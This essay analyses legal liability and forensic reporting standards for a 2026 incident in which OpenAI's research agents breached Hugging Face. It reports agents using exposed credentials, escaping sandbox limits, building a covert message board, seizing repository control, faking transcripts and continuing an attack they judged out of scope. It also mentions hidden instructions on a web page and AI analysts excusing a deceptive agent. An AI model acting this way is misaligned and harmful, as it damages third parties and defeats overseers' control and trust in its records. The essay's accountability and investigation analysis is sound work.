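A company can cause harm without being at fault if it takes every sensible precaution and its agent escapes through a flaw nobody knew about. Under strict liability, it may still have to pay. A company whose staff ignore an alert about its agents is at fault even if the break-in turns out to be the work of another company's model. A company that caused harm through carelessness may never have to pay if the victim doesn't sue. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in July that his company would not take legal action for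 the time being, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026).

### Several parties can be responsible at once

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a case from Australia. A user asked an AI agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The propositions below add invented details to that case.

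| Party | Proposition | Competing proposition |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | It knew from tests that the model often bypassed access controls, and released it without addressing this. | It tested for this behaviour with reasonable care and found no sign of it. |
| Deployer, the company that offered the agent | It let the agent run code against outside websites without anyone's approval. | It required approval for such actions, and the agent got round the requirement through an unknown flaw. |
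| User | The user realised that the agent would have to break in and told it to go ahead. | The user asked for a place and had no reason to expect a break-in. |
| Outside attacker | Someone hid instructions on the booking page telling the agent to exploit the system. | Nobody planted any instructions. |

The two propositions in each row exclude each other, but the first propositions from all the rows could be true together. A careless developer, a lax deployer, a reckless user and a malicious outsider might all have contributed to the same incident. Calculating a likelihood ratio for "the developer was careless" against "the user ordered the break-in" would be a mistake, because evidence for one doesn't rule out the other. "The agent acted on its own initiative" is also compatible with carelessness by the developer or the deployer, because it is an activity proposition and leaves open who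 should have prevented the activity.

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built the models, ran them and set the task, so it was the developer, deployer and user. Other parties may also have contributed to the harm, because some Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed online, and the agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software and in the repository software that OpenAI used. A court that found OpenAI negligent could still have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to others.

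### Why a model's intent does not settle a person's fault

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and intent means aiming at a result or, in some legal systems, being practically certain of it. All three concern a person or organisation, so a finding about what the model was trying to do does not establish or rule out any of them.

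An agent may break into a system deliberately even though its developer was careful, or because an engineer ordered it to. An agent's mistake may also result from human carelessness. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's misunderstanding of its scope is some evidence of carelessness, because its prompt had not specified which systems it could attack.

To use invented numbers, suppose that investigators find deliberate action by the model in 60 per cent of breaches at careless companies and 50 per cent of breaches at careful ones. The LR for carelessness is 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2, so finding deliberate action by the model barely supports the claim that the company was careless.

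The model's behaviour becomes far more relevant if someone at the company knew about it beforehand. After the breach, OpenAI searched its training records and found that agents had increasingly looked for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had then reinforced this behaviour. But OpenAI discovered this with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident. The discovery helps to show what OpenAI could have found out before July, which is relevant to negligence, but not that anybody there knew, which a finding of recklessness would normally require.

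### Current law in the United States and the European Union

Unauthorised access to a computer is an offence in the United States, but the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is aimed at people who gain access intentionally. That makes it hard to apply if no human intended the break-in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted by eNCA, says that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law currently treats an AI agent very differently. Matthew Tokson, another law professor, doubts that courts are ready to find criminal intent in anything that isn't human.

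Ryan Calo, also a law professor, thinks a criminal case against the company would probably fail. He says the defendant would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as going ahead despite being substantially certain the crime would occur. American criminal codes often require less for recklessness, only that someone consciously disregarded a substantial risk. Even under that standard, prosecutors would need evidence of what particular people knew. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* calls the intrusion a crime in substance but not in law, and proposes a new corporate offence to close the gap.

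A civil claim for negligence looks more promising, because the burden of proof is lower and the claimant doesn't have to prove intent. California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as Plural Policy's *AB 316* (2025) summarises it. Since January 2026, the state has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm, a rule explained in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. So in a California civil case, OpenAI could not use the defence that the agent entered Hugging Face's systems on its own initiative, even if that were true. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and point to the fault of others, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

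Foreseeability would probably be the main dispute. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, writes that people in the industry had long expected an incident like this. CNAS (2026), a think tank, cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". But Toner adds that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent such incidents. A defendant might argue from this that no reasonable precaution would have worked. A claimant could reply that a company that didn't know how to prevent such an incident should not have run the test.

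The most specific evidence on foreseeability comes from OpenAI's own technical report. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to search for it, and on 26 May other agents used such tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. If staff knew about either event at the time, an attack on Hugging Face in July was much easier to foresee. OpenAI states only that a team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, not that the team knew about the tokens. Calo expects foreseeability to be easier to prove in later cases because such an attack has now happened.

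Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to prove a lack of care but would still have to prove causation. Agent Liability, a legal website, reports that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply strict liability to AI systems from 9 December 2026. The directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face even if it had applied in July, because it compensates only individuals, and OpenAI never put its research model on the market. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made causation easier to prove by letting courts presume it in some cases, but Sardianos and colleagues note that the European Commission has withdrawn it.

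Many of these rules are built around a developer, a deployer and a user. Srinivasan (2026) objects that current debate assumes this simple chain, and that the EU's version leaves gaps when an agent behaves in ways its designers did not foresee. Proving causation is particularly hard when many agents contribute to the same harm.

### Which agents caused the harm?

HANSARD, the proposed system for recording what agents do, includes a causal test for such cases. The investigator replays the incident many times with one agent's actions removed and lets the other agents respond. The agent's systemic effect, v, is how much its removal reduces the probability of the harm:

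v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm if X is removed)

If the harm occurs in every unaltered replay, v(X) is simply the probability that removing X averts it.

This test can miss a cause when agents are interchangeable. Suppose agent A copies a private file, while agent B, which has the same credentials, stays idle but would have copied the file if A had not. Removing A averts nothing, because B steps in. Removing B averts nothing, because A has already done the job. Removing both averts the harm:

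v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0, v(A and B together) = 1

Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this pattern attribution laundering. An act is spread over so many spare agents that no single one seems to matter. They propose detecting it with a number called the synergy residual, ρ, which compares the effect of removing the whole group with the sum of the effects of removing each agent alone:

ρ = [v(all agents) − sum of v for each agent] / v(all agents)

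For A and B, the residual is (1 − 0 − 0) / 1 = 1. A residual near 1 means that the group as a whole produced the harm and no member was individually decisive. If B would have stepped in only 70 per cent of the time, removing A would avert the harm in the other 30 per cent, and the residual would be 0.7.

To test whether A was nevertheless a cause, the investigator holds B idle, as it was in the incident, and removes A again. This time the file is not copied, so A was a cause. B was not a cause, because it did nothing. The test follows a definition of causation by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which lets an investigator hold other events fixed only as they actually happened. Without that restriction, the investigator could make almost anything count as a cause by choosing circumstances that never occurred.

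Now suppose the agents form a chain. A finds the credentials, B uses them to copy the file, and neither could have done the other's part. Removing either one averts the harm, so v is 1 for A, 1 for B and 1 for both together:

ρ = (1 − 1 − 1) / 1 = −1

Sardianos and colleagues also propose dividing responsibility among agents with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It averages how much each agent's removal adds, across every order in which the investigator could remove the agents. A and B get half each in the chain, which seems reasonable. They also get half each when they are interchangeable, although B did nothing. The Shapley value is therefore a poor guide to blame on its own, and Sardianos and colleagues would report it with the residual. They also cite a study in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements, and they want HANSARD to supply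 evidence but never a verdict.

Nobody has run this test on the Hugging Face breach. If another agent would have used the credentials on the message board to run the first command a little later, removing JAN183411 alone would have prevented nothing. That would not help OpenAI, because every agent in the group belonged to it. The result would matter more if the agents belonged to several companies, because each could say that the harm would have happened without its agent.

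The same reasoning can extend to human decisions, although HANSARD applies it only to agents and events in the record. Suppose an engineer could have prevented a breach by stopping a run on Monday, and a manager could have prevented it by refusing to restart the run on Thursday. Each decision was necessary for the harm, as in the chain, so neither person can escape responsibility by pointing out that the other could also have prevented it.

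If the test finds no cause, that means only that there was none among the combinations the investigator tried. Sardianos and colleagues say this result must never count as exoneration. No one has studied how the residual behaves when some agents are interchangeable and others form a chain. HANSARD moves from agents to people by following the record of whom each agent was acting for, and gives weight to who could have foreseen the harm and who could have intervened.

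### The argument over "rogue" agents

Nguyen and colleagues think that calling agents "rogue" or "misaligned" helps a company defend itself, and they want investigators to start with the people responsible. Their report for Princeton University treats such incidents as "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which companies can be held accountable. They see no evidence that the agents could not have been controlled, and cite 64 days of warnings and decisions at OpenAI to support their case.

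| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. | It does not shut anything down. |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents that are scanning the internal network and using the software repository as a message board. | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 to 7 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator control of the repository. | It deploys partial fixes and resumes the evaluations. |
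| 19 to 29 July | After another alert, OpenAI confirms that its agents attacked Hugging Face. | It shuts down the research models on 23 July, stops training and other use on 25 July, and finds one version still running on 29 July. |

The decision to resume on 7 July looks hardest to defend. By then the company knew that agents had taken over part of its own infrastructure, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. Stopping was also practical. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a different model after it behaved unexpectedly.

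Parts of the timeline go beyond the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues describe the May warning as "ignored" and the June alert as "overridden", but OpenAI has disclosed only what staff observed and advised, not what they considered. The entry for 27 June also mentions METR's figures of 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, but these describe the board that agents built in July, so staff could have seen less than this in June. The delays after 20 July cannot have caused the breach, which was already over, though they may be relevant to how well OpenAI controlled the continuing risk.

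Responsibility also depends on who knew what. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board when they dealt with the July takeover. But it also says responders had linked the June activity to an improvised message board more than a week earlier. Either the information did not reach the leaders or they did not see its importance. A failure to pass on warnings could be negligent, but it makes recklessness by those leaders harder to prove.

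OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on fault. The technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account says they "should have". "Should have" is closer to an admission, although courts judge negligence by what people knew or ought to have known at the time. OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. American courts generally don't accept improvements made after an accident as proof of negligence, so the new rules would not establish that the old ones were inadequate.

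Other critics share the concern about language. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise a United Nations scientific panel's brief for treating the breach mainly as a problem of alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer quoted in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, calls talk of autonomy a convenient way for the company to avoid responsibility.

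Someone still has to explain the behaviour to prevent it from happening again. Tucker and colleagues' own account relies on such an explanation, since it assumes that an impossible task and weak rules led the agents to attack. If they are right, better tasks and enforced limits should help. But if training had made the model more likely to attack in many situations, a developer that fixed only the sandbox would face the same problem elsewhere.

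The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The number of developers affected suggests that the cause is not just poor management at one company, though several companies may have been careless in similar ways.

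Studying the models can also strengthen a case against management. When OpenAI tested its agents with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure in some cases fell by a factor of more than 100. This supports the critics' claim that ordinary safeguards would have made a large difference, and nobody could have measured that difference without experimenting on a model.

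OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim needs more caution, because the company has improved the system since the incident and the claim does not establish what the earlier version would have caught. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June staff received an alert and let the run continue.

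Nguyen and colleagues are right that investigators should assess responsibility by examining people's decisions, and that the records of those decisions deserve as much attention as the transcripts. But they go too far in treating questions about the model as a distraction, because the answers help establish which precautions would have worked and whether the company could have known it needed them.

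### Official inquiries and reporting rules

In September 2026, members of a US Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's Republican chair, asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI had detected the behaviour. A legal finding of recklessness would require evidence about what the people who resumed the tests understood. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reports that senators from both parties separately demanded information.

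The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers (Washenko, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI, and Nguyen and colleagues list further inquiries by the attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida. Subpoenas could produce the staff messages and approvals that the published accounts lack. As of early November, though, nearly everything the public knew came from OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, and Hugging Face.

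The breach also exposed gaps in the reporting rules. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the act's threshold for reporting. The act counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception significantly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

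OpenAI did notify the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns against concluding that the European system works well, because the duty to report has important limits. The rules may not cover the unreleased research model that carried out most of the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry, as GovAI points out.

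GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Such a rule might have required OpenAI to report its agents' internet access in May or their takeover of the repository in July, depending on the deadline and what its staff had recognised. GovAI also wants regulators to try safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. The terms would need to be drafted carefully, because an early report may also be the best evidence of what a company knew when it decided to continue.

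## Writing a report that claims no more than the evidence supports

Regulators, courts and the public will rarely read the transcripts behind an incident report, so they depend on its author to separate what investigators found from what they inferred. The rules below come mainly from the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for experts in England and Wales. This section extends them to AI incidents.

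### A structure for the report

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2024) asks experts to label their evaluation as an evaluation and to base it on the findings, the propositions and the background information. The Forensic Science Regulator also asks them to state where their data came from and how widely other experts' opinions might differ.

The table shows a short example report about one agent in the Hugging Face attack, written as if by an outside analyst who has read only the published accounts. The finding is the note, quoted earlier from METR, in which the agent called exploiting outside infrastructure "outside intended scope" but decided to continue.

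| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question asked | Did this agent represent the attack as outside what it was permitted to do? |
| Source propositions | The research model wrote the note / GPT-5.6 Sol wrote it. Not evaluated, because the published quotation does not identify the model. |
| Activity propositions | The agent continued on its own initiative / another agent had assigned it to the attack. Not evaluated. |
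| Intent propositions | The agent continued in order to help itself or other agents pass, while representing the attack as forbidden / with the same aim, while representing it as a permitted part of its task. |
| Responsibility propositions | Not addressed. The note contains no information about OpenAI's precautions. |
| Agreed facts | OpenAI ran the evaluation with some safeguards turned off. Its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. |
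| Assumptions | The quotation is accurate, the agent had not altered its written reasoning, and "continue" meant continuing the attack. |
| Finding | The note itself. |
| Strength of support | The note is more probable if the agent represented the attack as forbidden than if it represented it as permitted. This opinion rests on judgement alone, and other experts may disagree. |
| Not examined | The rest of the transcript, the task prompt, and how the model behaves in a replay. |
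| What would change the conclusion | A prompt that allowed attacks on outside systems, or tests in which agents with permission often wrote similar notes. |

The analyst did not use a stronger phrase, such as "much more probable", because the words "intended scope" are ambiguous. ExploitGym's instructions limited agents to one vulnerability, so the agent may have meant only that the scorer would reject this approach. METR, which had the transcript, treats the note as a decision to override ethical limits. An analyst with the same access might justifiably be more confident.

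Findings also need careful wording. The Forensic Science Regulator points out that "I found none of the material" is a fact, while "none of the material was present" may not be. Similarly, METR can report that its search found no agent that tried to alert a human, but saying that no agent tried is a stronger claim, because the search may have missed one.

The last two rows of the table matter most when investigators publish before they have all the records. METR wrote its first two drafts using about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI later estimated that these contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. METR learned only on its third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their transcripts. A report published after the second visit could have described every finding accurately and still left readers with too much confidence in the records.

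If the accused person or company gives no account of what happened, the Regulator lets the expert supply an alternative proposition, provided that the report identifies it as the expert's own and offers to revisit the evaluation if the other side responds. If there is no workable alternative, the expert should not claim that the findings support any proposition. The expert should also avoid the phrase "consistent with a deliberate attack", because the same findings may be just as consistent with a misunderstanding.

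### The source-level and activity-level fallacies

Meakin, Kokshoorn and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating forensic DNA evidence*, name two mistakes people make when they apply an opinion at one level to a higher one. One, the source-level fallacy, treats an opinion about whose DNA is in a sample as an opinion about whose blood or saliva it is. Suppose a bloodstain on a suspect's shoe contains DNA from both the suspect and the victim. Even overwhelming evidence that some of the DNA is the victim's does not establish that the blood is the victim's.

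The activity-level fallacy is treating an opinion about whose DNA or blood it is as an opinion about what someone did. Meakin and colleagues cite a cable-tie study on whether a man had tied up a robbery victim or had only handled the tie beforehand. The likelihood ratio (LR) ranged from 62 to 287.5, depending on the data used. An LR for whose DNA it was could easily be in the billions, so using that number to support a claim about what he did would vastly exaggerate the evidence.

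The AI hierarchy used here has no sub-source level, but the question of whose account a command came through serves a similar purpose. The sentences below are invented.

| Mistake | Faulty sentence | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Source-level fallacy | The commands came through the research model's account, so the research model wrote them. | The commands came through the research model's account. This is what we would expect if the research model wrote them, but another agent or an employee could also have used the account. |
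| Activity-level fallacy | The attack came through the model's account, so the model chose to attack. | The attack came through the model's account. Even if the model sent the commands, the account records do not help to decide whether it acted on its own initiative or on someone's instructions. |
| The same mistake at the intent level | The agent broke in on its own initiative, so it knew that it had no permission. | The agent broke in on its own initiative. Its written reasoning and its behaviour in replays are better evidence of whether it knew that it had no permission. |

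Readers may make these mistakes even when the expert avoids them, so an AI report that covers only the source should state that it does not address what prompted the model, what the model intended or who is responsible.

A single word can also imply an answer at a higher level. The Forensic Science Regulator contrasts "gripped" with "throttled", and tells experts they may describe a wound but not a legal "wounding". In an AI report, "used an exposed credential" is safer than "stole a credential", and the writer should leave "reckless" to the court.

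### Turning a likelihood ratio into words

Many readers find it hard to judge what an LR of 40 means, so forensic scientists often attach a phrase to each range of values. This is the Regulator's scale, where A and B are the competing propositions:

| LR | Phrase |
|---|---|
| About 1 to 3 | The observations are no more probable if A rather than B were true, so they do not help to decide between them. |
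| 3 to 10 | Slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Very much more probable |

If the LR is below 1, the expert can swap A and B and use the inverse, so an LR of 0.05 becomes 20 in favour of B. Every phrase describes the probability of the observations, not of the propositions, to guard against the transposed conditional.

In the earlier fingerprint example, adding derivatives of the suspected model to the alternatives reduced the LR from 95 to about 7.4. On this scale, that changes the wording for the same match from "more probable" to "slightly more probable", so a report has to state the alternative next to the wording.

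The scale also discards information about weak findings. An LR of 2.5 counts as no help, but three independent findings with that value give a combined LR of about 16. A report should keep the numbers where good data support them, so that others can combine them later.

The Forensic Science Regulator bases the choice between numbers and words on the quality of the data:

- With enough relevant, good-quality data, the expert gives the LR to two significant figures, or one if it is below 10.
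- With limited data that another expert can inspect, the expert gives an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable", together with the phrase.
- With only personal experience, the expert gives the phrase alone and states that it rests on experience.

If the inputs vary in quality, the report should be only as precise as the least precise one. SWGDAM (2025), a working group on DNA methods in the United States, requires laboratories to report a numerical weight for any DNA result that does not exclude the person of interest. This is reasonable for DNA because laboratories have data on how common each feature of a profile is.

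No comparable data exist on how often AI agents write that an action is forbidden when they think it is permitted, so an analyst should give no number for such a statement. The LR of 30 in the earlier example came from invented probabilities and should not appear in a real report.

The Regulator also forbids readers to convert a phrase based on experience back into a number, which will be hard to enforce because the scale lists the same phrases beside numbers. Morrison (2022), in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, objects more fundamentally to LRs based on untested judgement, and thinks that accepting them delays the move to measured data and statistical models. For AI incidents, following Morrison strictly would mean giving no opinion on strength for most findings about intent. The Regulator's approach seems better for now, as long as the writer of each report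 states that the judgement is untested and somebody starts testing it.

### What validation would require

Morrison argues that the only way to know how well a method works in a case is to test it under similar conditions. For AI incidents, researchers would have to stage some themselves so that they know the answers. They could run agents on a copy of a company's network and choose which model acts, what its prompt allows and whether a web page contains hidden instructions. In some incidents, a person should type the commands. Analysts would then receive the records without the answers.

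This would work well for questions about source and activity, because the researchers control both. Intent is harder, because researchers can forbid an action in the prompt but can't be sure that the model represented the action as forbidden. They could measure how well analysts distinguish agents given a clear prohibition from those given clear permission, but that is only a substitute for knowing how the agents represented their actions.

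The conditions also need to be realistic, with missing entries, altered transcripts and hundreds of agents. METR's check of its own time estimates shows why. METR estimated the times of individual actions from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, it hid about 139,000 of the known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the check mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate. The worst estimate was about nine hours out, and METR warns that times near the start or end of a transcript may be wrong by hours, so the 12-second figure does not support claims about the order of two events there.

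METR also checked how much its search for messages missed. An AI analyst looked for the writers of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and found three of them in the transcripts available at the time. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six, so the first search had missed at least half of those that could be found.

Definitions affect error rates too. METR's figure for interest in transcript tampering was at least 20 per cent, but it was about 50 per cent under looser criteria that included other ways of tampering with the scorer. Analysts should settle the definition before the test so that they can tell mistakes from disagreements about words.

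A method that reports LRs must also be well calibrated. An LR of 100 should turn up 100 times as often in test cases where the first proposition is true as in cases where the second is. A common measure of performance, which van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, review, is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) when the first proposition is true + average of log₂(1 + LR) when the second is true]

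A perfect method has a Cllr of 0, and a method that always reports an LR of 1 has a Cllr of 1. Suppose researchers test a method on 20 staged incidents, 10 by model M and 10 by other models. The method gives an LR of 100 for all 10 of M's incidents and 0.01 for nine of the others, but wrongly gives 100 for the last one. Its Cllr is about 0.35. If the wrong LR had been 10,000, the Cllr would be about 0.68. The LR would still favour the correct proposition in 19 of the 20 incidents, but the Cllr would be higher because the method gave stronger support to the wrong proposition in the remaining one.

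Analysts need testing, as do their methods. The Forensic Science Regulator prefers blind tests, in which experts do not know that a case is a test, but accepts that these are difficult to arrange. A staged AI incident would have to look real to both the analysts and the agents, since a model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test.

### The order in which analysts see information

Cognitive bias is subconscious, so analysts can't remove it by trying to be fair, but they can limit what they see and when. Meakin and colleagues recommend having someone who doesn't know the earlier results assess the case in advance, which makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards. The Regulator wants experts to see only the information their task requires, and finds a second opinion more valuable if the reviewer forms it before seeing the first.

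An analyst who has written the propositions about an AI incident without seeing the transcripts could also list the findings to expect if each were true, then read the transcripts, and read the company's explanation last. Someone judging whether a note shows that an agent knew it lacked permission doesn't need to know how much damage the agent did.

METR could not follow such an order. On its first visit it interviewed about eight OpenAI researchers while working from transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It needed the interviews to understand the data, but they also exposed it early to the company's view of what mattered. It partly compensated by reading random passages and asking for broader data.

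METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI drew partly on METR's investigation when writing it. Agreement between the two is therefore not necessarily independent confirmation.

### AI analysts and their sympathies

METR says it could not have done the work in the time available without its analysis agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. These agents tended to be biased in favor of the agents they were reading about, and one example shows how hard that bias is to correct.

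The AI analyst that wrote up the malicious change titled "Draft: CI diagnostics" did not make clear that the agent behind it was being deceptive. METR asked another AI analyst, a similar model, to review the case. Its account was more lenient, saying that the first analyst may have *overstated* the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

Using models from different developers would reduce the chance that they all share the same bias. Investigators could also mix in staged transcripts with known answers to measure how often each model excuses bad behaviour, and have people read a random sample in full. These precautions may be awkward in practice. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards at first interfered when METR used the model to read the hacking transcripts, and OpenAI had to provide access to it without those safeguards. Another company's model might have the same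 problem, and OpenAI would have to let it read confidential records.

### Was METR's investigation independent?

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and requested one of the seven agreed questions, whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. Besides the omissions described earlier, the agreement left out how far the intrusion went.

METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The private version had more than a hundred excerpts of the agents' original reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the published one. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

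Critics argue that nobody should call such a report independent. OpenAI controls the scope and the redactions, and it could refuse to invite the investigators back if it disliked what they wrote. The company also gets credit for openness without giving outsiders the powers that official accident investigators have.

METR openly gives its reasons for accepting these terms. It doesn't want to discourage AI companies from inviting investigators, and its work depends on good relationships with them. It admits that its concern about discouraging them affected its judgement, including on redactions. It also considers OpenAI forthcoming, because the company invited it back twice and supplied far more data than it did at first.

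The critics are right that "independent" is too strong a word and that "external" would be more accurate. But METR's findings are not all equally doubtful, and a reader can ask of each how likely it would be to survive OpenAI's review if it were false. OpenAI had little reason to welcome a false claim that a model it sells took part in the attack, so that finding is hard to attribute to the company's influence. The absence of a finding is much weaker evidence. The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI, the incident also compromised credentials on four other platforms, but the agreement did not cover attacks unrelated to Hugging Face. The lack of findings about such attacks in METR's report is therefore no sign that they did not happen.

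METR states at the top of its report that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is a useful safeguard against undisclosed deletions, but it doesn't cover the changes of emphasis and tone. Future investigators could publish a list of every change the company requested, noting whether they accepted each one and describing confidential passages only in general terms.
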